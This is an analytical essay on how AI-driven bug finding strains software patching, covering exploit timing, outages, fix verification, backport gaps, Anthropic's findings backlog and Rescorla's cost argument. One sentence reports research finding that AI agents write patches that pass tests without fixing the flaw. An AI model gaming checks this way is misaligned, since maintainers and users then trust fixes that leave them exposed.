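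Experts used to need a lot of time to work out a flaw from its fix, but AI makes this faster. Google reported in November that attackers were using language models and agents to study security patches and find the flaws they fix, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

It is harder to tell whether attacks now come sooner. CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck found the average time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But Lbath and colleagues found that the median was two to five days and had not shortened since 2022. Both results can be true, because a few flaws first exploited years after publication can greatly raise the average but barely affect the median. If attackers start exploiting such flaws sooner, the average falls while the median stays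 about the same.

Both figures cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers use. For those flaws, a median of 43 days to install a fix is far too slow if attacks begin within a week.

Secrecy before a release is weakening too. Open-source projects do much of their work in public, so clues to a flaw may be visible before users can get the repaired version. For example, a developer may add the fix to a public repository days before its release. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, making the agreed period of secrecy less effective. He concludes that projects need to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

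A single security fix used to be fairly well hidden among hundreds of ordinary changes, because few people had time to examine them all. An AI agent can read every change on the day it appears. Flaws are also harder to keep secret because other people may find them independently. For example, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

Secrecy can still give projects some time. A project can prepare its fix in a private copy of the code and publish it together with the release, although distributors then need private warning to be ready the same day. Mozilla restricts access to the details of fixed security bugs until most Firefox users have the update. This slows attackers by withholding the developers' explanation of the flaw, but the repaired code is still public. Madhavapeddy therefore makes a stronger case for shortening the gap between a visible fix and a release than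 for abandoning private reporting.

### The November 2026 outages

Pressure to install updates fast raises the risk that one will break something. A run of outages in November 2026 drew public attention to this risk.

| Date | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A server upgrade failed because of a hidden defect in a network fix first deployed in the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Work to replace copper wire with fiber flooded an older system with data |
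| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affected internal hardware systems |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Patching after October's warning about PHP |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The NSA said only that a classified network had gone offline during scheduled maintenance. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to the PHP patches, telling Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards.

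The evidence for the other outages is weaker. Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems, according to three people who spoke to The Washington Sun. Stanciuc repeats this account but notes that The Next Web has not verified it. In public, JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. It did not explain the purpose of its summer network fix, which may have been unrelated to security.

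The grounding of flights, the most disruptive of the five outages, began with a cabling job, according to officials cited in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The article also quotes Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, who thinks nobody has fully explained any of the outages. Five prominent cases can't show that security updates now cause more failures than they used to, because that would require a comparison with ordinary weeks.

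Urgent patching can take down an important system, as the NSA's case shows, but waiting also has risks. On the day the NSA's network failed, CISA was urging organizations to install a fix for a critical Java flaw that the startup Calif had found with the help of AI.

An administrator can weigh the risk of installing each update untested against the risk of waiting to test it. As an invented example, suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of taking a service down for half a day, an expected loss of 0.01 days, and a week of testing would avoid that loss. If there is a 1% chance that a break-in during that week stops the service for 30 days, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 days, and the administrator should install the update at once. If the chance is only one in 10,000, the expected loss from waiting is 0.003 days, and testing first is better. A single rule for all updates therefore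 works badly. The better choice depends mostly on whether attackers are using the flaw and can reach the machine, which an organization also needs to know when prioritizing fixes.

Administrators can also reduce the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first and keeping a way to return to the old version. If a bank updates 100 of its 10,000 servers and something breaks, 99% of them still work. However, a short trial won't reveal every problem. Microsoft had begun to deploy its faulty fix months before the outage. Installing many updates together also makes a failure harder to trace, and a congressional official told The Washington Sun that organizations were trying to install many patches at once.

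### Protection before a patch arrives

Without a patch, an administrator may still be able to turn off the vulnerable feature or block access to it from the internet. Canonical now aims to give users a safe workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's publication, well before the patch is ready. Where no safe workaround exists, it plans to say so and recommend general measures to make the system harder to attack, as Slashdot reports. Turning off a feature can cause problems for users who need it.

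A security product can also filter the traffic to a vulnerable program, blocking anything that looks like an attack on a known flaw. The security company Trend Micro, for example, often protects its customers this way before vendors release patches, partly because it owns the Zero Day Initiative and so learns of many flaws when researchers report them. It has no such head start on flaws that attackers find first, and a filter may miss an attack that takes an unexpected form.

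Broader measures can protect against flaws nobody has found yet. If a hospital keeps its scanners on a separate network from its email, an attacker who breaks into a mail server can't easily reach the scanners. Firefox's sandbox limits damage in a similar way.

An organization can also reduce the number of patches it has to install by removing software it doesn't need. OpenSSF recommends this, but in the Linux Foundation's survey, 60% of respondents reported that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their code, while 16% reported a decrease.

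## Checking that the flaw is gone

A project can announce that it has fixed a flaw when only part of the work is done. Suppose a malformed picture makes an image library write outside its allocated memory. "Fixed" could mean that this picture no longer causes the error, that no picture can cause it, that every version the project still supports has the repair, or that a hospital scanner that uses the library now runs a repaired version. The first claim can be true while the other three are false, so each needs its own evidence.

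### Running the reproducer again

The easiest check is to run the reproducer on the program before and after the patch, with the same build settings and memory-error detector. It should cause an error in the old version and none in the new one. The run on the old version guards against a false success, because a reproducer can stop working due to an unrelated change, such as one that moves data around in memory and hides the flaw.

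Even a reliable result covers only one way of reaching the flaw. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, note that vulnerability reports often describe a single route of attack, so developers fix the code on that route first and discover the other routes later.

In March 2026, the developers of the webmail program Roundcube patched a flaw that let attackers make the mail server contact machines on its own private network. The patch blocked links to private addresses, but attackers can write the same address in several ways or use a domain name that points to it. Closing those gaps took three more CVEs, in May, July and August, according to *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026). A test with the originally reported link would presumably have passed after the March patch.

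In a similar case, Microsoft released a patch in February 2026 for a Windows flaw that attackers were already using. The security company Akamai found a way around the patch, and Microsoft fixed this second flaw in April. Attackers exploited it too. Microsoft didn't mention the first CVE in its April advisory, so a customer reading it would not learn that February's patch had been incomplete.

### Removing the cause

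To show that the cause is gone, someone has to explain what the program did wrong, confirm that the patch changes it, and try related inputs. In the cloakroom, a tester would try to collect a coat with no ticket, then with another theater's ticket, then with last week's ticket. The tester would also check that the attendant still hands over the coat for a valid ticket.

Developers can keep such checks as regression tests, which they rerun whenever somebody changes the program. A regression test fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code, so if a developer later rewrites the function and leaves out the fix, the test fails before the flaw reaches users.

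A regression test covers only the inputs its author thought of, and one copied from the reproducer covers no more than the reproducer does. An AI agent can also write a patch that passes the tests without fixing the flaw, as Mierczuk and colleagues found. Hiding some tests from the agent makes this harder.

A check added to fix a flaw can look right and still fail. Linux developers once tried to fix a flaw in a file system by rejecting any count above a maximum. But the program stored the count in a form that allowed negative numbers, so a very large value could appear negative and pass the check. The complete fix came 18 days later.

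Qi and colleagues took this example from a study of 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches. The National Vulnerability Database linked 1,646 of them to more than one patch, and three researchers examined all of those by hand. The first patch was incomplete in 641 cases, and a patch introduced a new bug in 119. Together, these cases make up at most 3% of the 25,113 CVEs. The most common reason for multiple patches, in 830 cases, was that the same flaw existed in several branches or projects.

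The 3% figure is probably too low, because a database entry lists a second patch only if somebody links it. A follow-up fix like Roundcube's also gets its own CVE, which leaves the original record with one patch. Lbath and colleagues cite a larger share, about 7% of security fixes, which may be closer.

A fix can also take several changes. *Beyond a Single Commit* (2026) describes a tool that searches a project's history for every change belonging to a fix. It identified fixes for 3,269 vulnerabilities in 30 mostly large projects, and 756 of those fixes (23%) consisted of several changes. About 48% of these were complete within a week and 81% within a month. A company that copies the first change into its own version before the fix is complete may wrongly believe it is protected.

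Reports of broken fixes have increased in 2026. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security searched every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed advisory for fixes that a later advisory called incomplete or bypassable. Markovic reports that the share of such fixes among open-source fixes on GitHub rose about eightfold in 2026, after years at a low, steady rate.

More people, with better tools, may be testing patches, so this doesn't prove that developers have become eight times worse at writing them. Yomtov found that fixes for flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities were about four times as likely to be reported broken as other fixes from the same vendors. He thinks this is probably because more people study them. Hasty or AI-written patches could also contribute, but Yomtov's figures can't separate these causes.

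### Searching for similar bugs

A programmer who misunderstands a rule may break it in several places, and other programmers may copy the faulty code. After a fix, it is therefore worth describing the mistake in general terms and searching for it elsewhere.

The maintainer of radare2, pancake, used AI agents to look for similar bugs. An agent took the patch and the reproducer for a bug, worked out the pattern behind it, and searched a particular area of the code for the same pattern. Pancake could repeat the cycle of investigating a finding, fixing it, reviewing the fix, and looking for similar mistakes. Pancake says the original 372 reports grew to roughly 1,500 findings this way.

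Those findings include some duplicates and design problems, but they still show that a reproducer's failure to trigger a bug after a patch is weak evidence that the flaw is gone. Anthropic's proposed patches often left similar bugs nearby, and a maintainer who applied them and reran only the supplied reproducers could have closed many reports without noticing the remaining bugs.

If the same mistake turns up in dozens of places, changing the design may work better than repairing each place, as when Mozilla froze JavaScript prototypes. But a redesign takes longer, and the flaws may stay open until it is finished.

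### Backport gaps

Many projects develop new features in a main branch and keep separate release branches for older versions that people still use. A fix in the main branch doesn't reach the release branches unless someone copies or merges it. To confirm that every supported version has the fix, the maintainer has to list those versions and test each one.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looks for what he calls backport gaps, where a fix is in a project's main code but missing from its latest release. In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he says his scans have produced results "in the thousands", though he doesn't say in that part of the discussion how many he has confirmed.

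Nisimi says the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, because the description of the change often cited a security advisory. Backporting is largely manual, since only the maintainer knows which versions the project still supports. Some projects have a label that is supposed to start the process automatically, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails. Meanwhile, attackers can read the fix in the public code and use the flaw against the current release.

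The largest count concerns GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests, builds and publishes software by following instructions in each project's workflow files. An unsafe workflow can let an attacker steal passwords or tamper with a release. In 2025, for example, an attacker altered a component that many workflows loaded by a movable label, and every workflow that used the label then ran the malicious code.

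In *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.9 million changes to workflow files. They ran a scanner on each file before and after the change, and counted the change as a security fix if it removed at least one weakness and added none. They found 69,865 fixes in 24,238 projects. They then scanned the current version of every release branch to which a fix could apply.

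| State of the release branch | Branches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still has the weakness | 224,392 | 47.3% |
| No longer has the weakness, or never did | 78,907 | 16.6% |
| Doesn't contain the workflow file | 171,191 | 36.1% |
| Total | 474,490 | 100% |

Of the branches that contain the file, 74% still have the weakness. These branches belong to 30% of the projects, and one project has 2,971 of them.

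Only 19,476 branches lost the weakness more than a day after the main branch was fixed, which suggests a deliberate backport. The median delay among these was 243 days. Another 41,408 branches lost the weakness on the same day as the main branch, probably through an automatic merge. One project accounts for 5,581 of the apparent deliberate backports, so the median may not describe a typical project.

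Scanner errors are unlikely to explain the gap. When two of the researchers checked 200 files by hand, 96.8% of the scanner's findings were correct, and it had found 99.1% of the weaknesses present. Abandoned branches don't fully explain it either. In a random sample of 600 branches, 46.5% of those updated in the previous six months had the weakness.

But the researchers identified release branches by name, which doesn't show that a project still supports them. They reported 176 cases to maintainers, starting with the most recently updated branches. Maintainers confirmed 44 and declined 62, 34 of them because they had no plans to maintain the branch and 22 because they thought the weakness didn't apply to them. They didn't answer the other 70. The 47.3% is therefore good evidence that fixes often stay in the main branch, but it overstates how many supported releases are exposed. The figure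 is for weaknesses in workflow files, and the rate for flaws in program code could be quite different.

Often the fix can't be copied unchanged because the old and new versions of a file differ too much. In 60.5% of the unpatched branches, the place where the original fix went no longer existed. Verbatim copying gave an acceptable result in only 18% of 12,000 test cases. A tool built by Ma and colleagues, which finds the right place by its content and uses a language model to help with hard cases, succeeded in up to 68%. Success means passing automated checks. The researchers could run only 17 of the patched workflows, all of which worked.

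Maintainers can also close a gap by deleting the old branch, as they did in 14 of the 16 cases resolved so far. This stops new users from building on the branch, but it doesn't protect people who already have a copy.

### Patched upstream and installed

A patch protects users only if their machines are running it. An administrator has to check which version is installed and whether the program has restarted since the update, because a running program can keep using the old code. Other applications on the machine may contain their own copies of a vulnerable library.

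Scanners that look only at version numbers can be wrong about whether a flaw is gone. CyberDefenders' *Backporting* gives the example of a PHP fix that reached Red Hat's Linux distribution as a backport. The version number stayed at 5.3, so such a scanner would report the repaired machine as vulnerable. A scanner can also report a vulnerable machine as safe if an advisory lists a release as fixed but that release lacks the backport.

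Some machines stay vulnerable for years after a fix is available. Orca Security reported in 2026 that 46% of organizations were still exposed to Log4Shell, a Log4j flaw that has had a fix since 2021. Orca sells security tools, so it may benefit from reporting a high figure, and a single forgotten copy of the vulnerable software may be enough for an organization to count as exposed.

Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as "patched upstream" at a much earlier point, when the maintainers have created and released a fix. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, of which 629 were patched upstream. Anthropic warns that this doesn't guarantee the fix is widely installed. A flaw in the image library would be counted on the day the library's maintainer released the new version, even if every hospital scanner still ran the old one. The definition also doesn't require anyone to search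 for similar bugs or check older branches.

The meaning of the label may also have changed. In May, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defined it as a patch that "has landed" after the report, which could include unreleased code. Trail of Bits uses different categories for its own patching initiative. In August, it listed 466 fixes that projects had merged and 213 awaiting a decision. A merged fix may still be waiting for a release, so Trail of Bits' 466 and Anthropic's 629 don't measure the same thing.

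### Fixes without an advisory

Maintainers sometimes release a fix without saying that it repairs a vulnerability. They may not recognize the bug as a security flaw or may not want to spend hours on an advisory, and some keep quiet on purpose. According to PentesterLab (2026), critics complained for years that Linux kernel developers fixed security bugs with no CVE or advisory. The developers considered a security fix just another fix. By staying silent, they also avoided telling attackers where to look, although AI agents that read every change now make such fixes harder to hide.

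Users may stay vulnerable when a security fix isn't announced as one. A distributor that searches advisories for fixes to backport may miss it, and an administrator who installs only security updates may skip it.

Unannounced fixes are hard to count because no public record separates them from ordinary changes. On May 22, Anthropic knew of 97 patched findings, 88 of which had a CVE or a GitHub Security Advisory (GitHub's own public notice), so nine had neither. The same subtraction doesn't work for November, when the dashboard listed 733 identifiers and only 629 patches, because one finding can have both kinds of identifier and an identifier can come before the patch.

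Those figures also cover only flaws that Anthropic was tracking. Anyone can scan a project before and after each change, as Ma and colleagues did, but a scanner detects only the kinds of flaws it has rules for. Even whoever found a flaw can fail to notice that it has been fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

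### The ledger of hashes

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw, so for each finding it has reported or plans to report, it puts a cryptographic hash of the details in a public ledger. Outsiders can use the hash to check those details later. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, for which there is no publicly known practical way to recover a text from its hash or to write a second text with the same hash.

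Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the ledger contains only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic sends the report, it adds the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date. When the disclosure period ends, it reveals the project and the type of bug. Anyone can then compute the hash of the published details and compare it with the earlier entry. If the hashes match, Anthropic has not rewritten the finding since, for example to make it resemble a flaw that somebody else discovered.

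The ledger's dates are weaker evidence. Anthropic takes each commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. To prove that a hash was public by a certain day, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved by then. Garrity of VulnCheck found around September that the ledger had received only two bulk updates, which made some of its dates misleading.

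A matching hash also doesn't show that the flaw was real or that its status is correct. Garrity found 245 withdrawn entries, which keep their hashes and dates. At the time, the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Infrequent updates might explain some of the difference.

The ledger also can't prove that Anthropic left nothing off. It had 7,349 entries on November 2, compared with 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic lists only findings it has reported or intends to report. In June, VulnCheck noticed that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE Anthropic had named in its first Glasswing report. The flaw was on the dashboard's CVE list by November. VulnCheck could spot the omission only because Anthropic had already made the flaw public. If Anthropic found 100 flaws and listed 90, all 90 hashes could match, and an outsider still couldn't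 tell that ten were missing.

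## How fast findings move through the process, and whether risk falls

Each stage of the process can handle only the findings that the stage before it has finished, so the slowest stage limits how many get fixed. Suppose a team triages ten findings a day but can patch only two. If it starts triaging 20 a day, it still patches two a day, and the backlog of findings waiting for a patch grows faster.

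The slowest stage also limits how many vulnerabilities reach the end of the process. If that stage is the maintainers' work, finding flaws faster only adds to their backlog.

Little's law, named after the management scientist John Little, relates the length of a line to the time people spend in it:

items waiting = arrival rate × average wait

By Little's law, if two visitors join a line each minute and wait five minutes on average, the line contains ten people on average. The law holds whatever order the attendant serves people in, but it describes long-run averages and fails if the line keeps growing.

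Pesoli and colleagues apply similar reasoning to cost. They divide the whole cost of a search by the number of genuine vulnerabilities it produces:

cost per accepted fix = (finding + validating + preparing fixes + maintainers' work) ÷ (candidates × share that are genuine)

Suppose 100 candidates cost $10 each to find and $100 each to validate. Half are genuine, and fixing each of those and releasing the fix costs another $800. The total is $51,000, or $1,020 per fix. If finding the candidates cost nothing, each fix would still cost $1,000.

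### Anthropic's queue in November 2026

Anthropic's dashboard gives a count for most of the stages.

| Point in the process | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 629 |

Findings pile up at three stages. About 28,000 candidates had neither been through outside review nor been sent straight to a maintainer, assuming that no finding took both routes. The outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 findings that Anthropic had not yet reported, though some are duplicates that may never need reporting. Maintainers had received another 4,458 findings that had no known fix.

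Anthropic calls human triage the "rate limiting step", which explains the backlog of findings waiting for triage. But maintainers fix vulnerabilities much more slowly than they receive reports, so hiring more reviewers would mostly move findings from Anthropic's queue to the maintainers'.

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. Over the next 164 days, it reported 3,491 more, about 21 a day, and learned of 532 more fixes, about 3.2 a day. At about 3.2 fixes a day, maintainers would need about 3.8 years to work through the 4,458 open reports, even if Anthropic sent no new ones.

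Little's law, which says that average queue length equals arrival rate times average wait, gives the longest queue maintainers could have while meeting the usual deadlines on average. At 21 new reports a day, an average wait of 90 days means a queue of about 1,900 reports. An average wait of 30 days, the deadline Anthropic will set for serious flaws from January, means a queue of about 640. The actual queue was already more than twice the 90-day figure and was growing by about 18 reports a day.

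Discovery sped up in the autumn, but the rate of known fixes rose only slightly. Around the start of September, Garrity recorded 26,153 candidates and 421 patches on the dashboard. Anthropic had therefore added roughly 30 candidates a day over the summer, and it added about 200 a day over the next two months. Known fixes rose from about 3.1 a day to 3.5. Because fixes lag behind reports, some of the autumn's findings may still lead to patches.

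Security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that the early figures showed maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most of the reports were still within their 90-day window, it was probably missing some fixes in its count, and it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

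The first reason no longer explains much. By November 2, the 1,596 reports sent by May 22 were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those reports, 967 of the reports (61%) would still have had no known fix.

### Why 3.8 years is only a rough illustration

Some of the open reports will never lead to a fix that Anthropic counts. Maintainers may have fixed the flaw without an advisory or decided not to fix it, and some of the unreviewed reports may be wrong. If maintainers have fixed twice as many flaws as Anthropic knows of, and a quarter of the remaining reports need no fix, the existing backlog would take about 1.2 years to clear instead of 3.8. But the backlog would still grow, because about 16 reports needing a fix would arrive each day and maintainers would fix only 6.5.

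One maintainer's experience suggests that the rate of fixes could also rise above the dashboard's average of 3.2 a day. Pancake, who maintains Radare2, fixed about 200 flaws in four days with help from AI. At the dashboard's average rate, 680 projects together took two months to produce that many known fixes. Few projects, though, have a maintainer who knows nearly all the code and an employer willing to pay for the time.

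Each of those 680 projects also has its own queue of reports. One project may clear it in a week, while another may have nobody left to respond. Anthropic had no recorded reply to 1,452 of its reports.

The average wait matters less if maintainers deal with the worst flaws first, and they seem to. As of May, they had patched 75 of about 530 reports rated high or critical (14%) and 22 of the roughly 1,066 others (2%). To keep doing this as the queue grows, they need reliable severity ratings. Garrity found that among ledger entries rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, so Claude's ratings give maintainers little help in choosing what to fix first.

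Anthropic's statement that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average can be consistent with a wait of years, because an average over completed patches leaves out every report that is still waiting. If a maintainer fixes one flaw in two weeks and leaves six others untouched for a year, the average time to patch is still two weeks.

### Rescorla's argument

Clearing the backlog of findings is worthwhile only if the fixes prevent more harm than they cause. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla doubted that they usually do. He used data up to May 2003, long before AI systems searched code, but he clearly sets out what must be true for finding flaws to be worthwhile.

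A researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software, and doesn't know of anyone else who has found it, can report it to the vendor. If the vendor then publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners are slow to update. Rescorla calls the cost of these attacks C_pub.

If the researcher says nothing, there may be no attacks at all, because perhaps nobody will find the flaw again. But if an attacker does find it, there will be a period of secret attacks, which cost C_priv. Eventually somebody notices, the vendor publishes a fix, and the public attacks follow as before. If p is the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting it lowers the expected cost only when

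p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, suppose publication would lead to 100 break-ins, and secret attacks would add 50. Reporting then helps only if p is above 100/150, or 67%. If users install updates quickly enough to cut the break-ins after publication to 10, p needs to be above only 10/60, or 17%. Finding flaws therefore reduces break-ins if attackers would probably have found the same ones and users install the fixes promptly.

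Rescorla thought p was low because, if a program contains a vast number of flaws and people find them in random order, an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw as someone else. He looked for signs that flaws were running out, such as fewer discoveries as a program aged, but found only weak evidence. The most favorable curve he could fit to his data gives any particular flaw about a 22% chance of discovery within a year.

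He also argued that reporting a flaw might not be worthwhile even if someone else were certain to rediscover it, because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. Economists express this preference as a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, Rescorla calculated, an attacker's discovery of the flaw would have to cause about 12% more harm than a researcher's to justify reporting it immediately. At a rate of 12%, it would have to cause 52% more. He considered even the lower figure unlikely, since secret attacks tend to come to light, after about a month by one estimate at the time.

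Rescorla's conclusion applied only to the routine publication of new flaws of known kinds. He accepted that the calculation changes when attackers are already using a flaw, or when a vendor can fix it without revealing it. He also thought research into new kinds of flaw and into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

AI has weakened Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in random order. He noted that if everyone found them in the same order, someone else would soon find any flaw a researcher kept secret. People who run similar models on the same code come closer to finding flaws in the same order, as the duplicate reports to curl and PHP show. Garrity expects other people to find and fix more of the flaws Anthropic has found before Anthropic reports them.

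In the break-in example, a higher rediscovery rate greatly shortens the time the software would have to stay in use before the chance of rediscovery passed the threshold, as the table shows. The 5.7% rate is the older estimate for privately held zero-days, and the 30% rate is invented. The calculation treats everyone who rediscovers the flaw as an attacker, as Rescorla did, and ignores discounting.

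| | Rediscovery at 5.7% a year | Rediscovery at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow updates (threshold 67%) | About 19 years | About 3 years |
| Fast updates (threshold 17%) | About 3 years | About 6 months |

Nobody has measured how often attackers now find the same flaws as defenders, because attackers don't publish what they find. Nearly all the evidence that different people find the same flaws comes from those who report them. Attackers using weaker models probably find the easier flaws first, so those are the most urgent to report. Attackers may not yet be able to find a subtle flaw that only a restricted model can detect, but Anthropic expects many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon.

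AI also affects C_pub, the other side of Rescorla's inequality. He warned that C_pub would rise if attackers could quickly turn patches into attacks, and Google reports that attackers now use AI to study patches. He also pointed out that automatic updates lower C_pub, so the case for finding flaws is much stronger for a browser that updates itself than for a library inside thousands of hospital scanners.

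C_pub can be close to zero for a company that repairs a service on its own servers, because customers have nothing to install and the company doesn't have to reveal the flaw to anyone. Reporting such a flaw internally is worthwhile if there is any real chance an attacker would find it, provided the fix isn't too expensive or disruptive.

Rescorla's calculation also considers one flaw at a time, so it undervalues discoveries that lead to broader fixes. Mozilla, for example, blocked a whole route of attack by freezing JavaScript prototypes. A single report can also lead a maintainer to several similar bugs. The benefit in these cases doesn't depend on whether an attacker would have found the reported flaw.

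### Have attackers used the flaws that AI found?

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) looked for attacks on flaws found with AI. He combined his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a list from a research group at Berkeley. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities on the two lists (1.3%), including flaws in Windows, the Linux kernel and BeyondTrust's software. They had exploited one of the 126 Anthropic findings with published CVEs, a flaw in the publishing system Ghost.

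Garrity gives a figure of 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general and concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to attract attacks. The 1.4% is not quite comparable with the 1.3% for AI-found flaws, because it is the 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, whatever their age, divided by the number of new CVEs. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of those 495 flaws had been public for more than a year. Leaving them out lowers the figure to about 1%. With only 14 AI-found cases, the gap between 1% and 1.3% could easily be due to chance, so the correction doesn't overturn Garrity's conclusion.

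The wider trend was also fairly reassuring. The number of newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while new CVEs rose 45%. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, similar to 2024 and 2025.

Attackers did seem to exploit flaws sooner. Garrity says the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 to 80 days, though CyberScoop reported these figures as averages. Lbath and colleagues found a much shorter median. Since Garrity's figures are also medians, the difference is probably because the two analyses cover different sets of flaws. VulnCheck's set includes 55 that had been public for more than four years when evidence of exploitation appeared.

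July was early to draw conclusions, because attackers had had little time to use the flaws found by Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April, or by similar programs at Microsoft and OpenAI, which began in May. If half of all exploited flaws take more than 80 days to be attacked, many attacks on flaws found in the spring would have come after Garrity's count ended.

It is also unclear how to judge the value of finding flaws from a low rate of exploitation. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) makes the optimistic case. It argues that vendors found much of the year's record number of flaws themselves, including most of those fixed in one recent Chrome update, and that attackers never reach a flaw the vendor has already patched.

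But attackers might never have used most of those flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite Google's count of only 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, and point out that attackers often have cheaper options than developing a new exploit, such as using stolen passwords, exploiting known flaws or tricking an employee. If attackers don't exploit 98.7% of AI-found flaws, defenders may have fixed them in time, or the flaws may have posed little danger to begin with.

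To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often attackers had found a flaw before its publication. Attackers were exploiting about 23% of all 495 flaws by the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. The announcements can't have prompted those attacks. Garrity doesn't give the same breakdown for the 14 AI-found flaws. Attackers began exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw within four days after its publication, which is the kind of harm Rescorla worried about.

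None of these figures is much use for assessing the backlog itself, because most of its flaws have no public record to match with an attack. An attacker who found such a flaw independently would also have good reason to keep it secret.

### AI-assisted attacks since September

Software makers issued record numbers of patches during the summer, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). At the start of November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. But Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, as reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

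Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agents built for authorized security testing. These agents are fast, thorough and cheap to run, but easy to detect.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these agents exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples included a forgotten key, which is a kind of password that programs use, and an unprotected interface (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). No software update will stop a company from leaving a key in a public place.

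The rise is therefore weak evidence that the large number of newly found flaws is causing attacks, and better evidence that attackers have become faster, which makes late patching more dangerous. The reports from early and late November are compatible, because more attackers could be using AI against old weaknesses without an equal rise in attacks on new ones.

At least one AI-assisted attack doesn't fit the pattern of old weaknesses that the NCSC describes, though one case can't establish a trend. In November, CISA drew attention to a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labeling medical images. AI agents had exploited it as a zero-day, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

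David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Attackers can let an agent try things freely because a failed attack usually does them little harm. Automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on, and a bad automatic repair could shut down a hospital's records system.

### Whether the backlog is a danger or a passing cost

A flaw on a list is no more dangerous than it was before anyone found it, as long as the list stays private. The concern about the backlog is that attackers could learn of flaws before they are fixed. Someone could steal a list of thousands of unfixed flaws and their reproducers. Other people with similar models could find the same flaws. A finder may also have to publish a flaw under its own deadline before the maintainer has a fix.

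According to Garrity, more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed the disclosure deadline in the company's own policy by July, and the company had made no new disclosures. Publishing the findings on time could have put users at risk, but delaying disclosure reduces the pressure to write a fix.

Even successful patching creates a period of risk. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. If a hospital receives ten times as many fixes and installs them no faster, attackers can study many more flaws still present on its machines. The backlog moves from the maintainers to the hospital, where it is more dangerous because the flaws are public.

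The argument for patience is that many of the flaws AI finds today have built up in old code over decades, and each needs a correct fix only once. Developers can also use the same models to check new code before they release it. Anthropic therefore calls the present an "interim period" of fast discovery and slow patching, after which important software should be much safer. That outcome depends partly on whether the supply of findable flaws shrinks.

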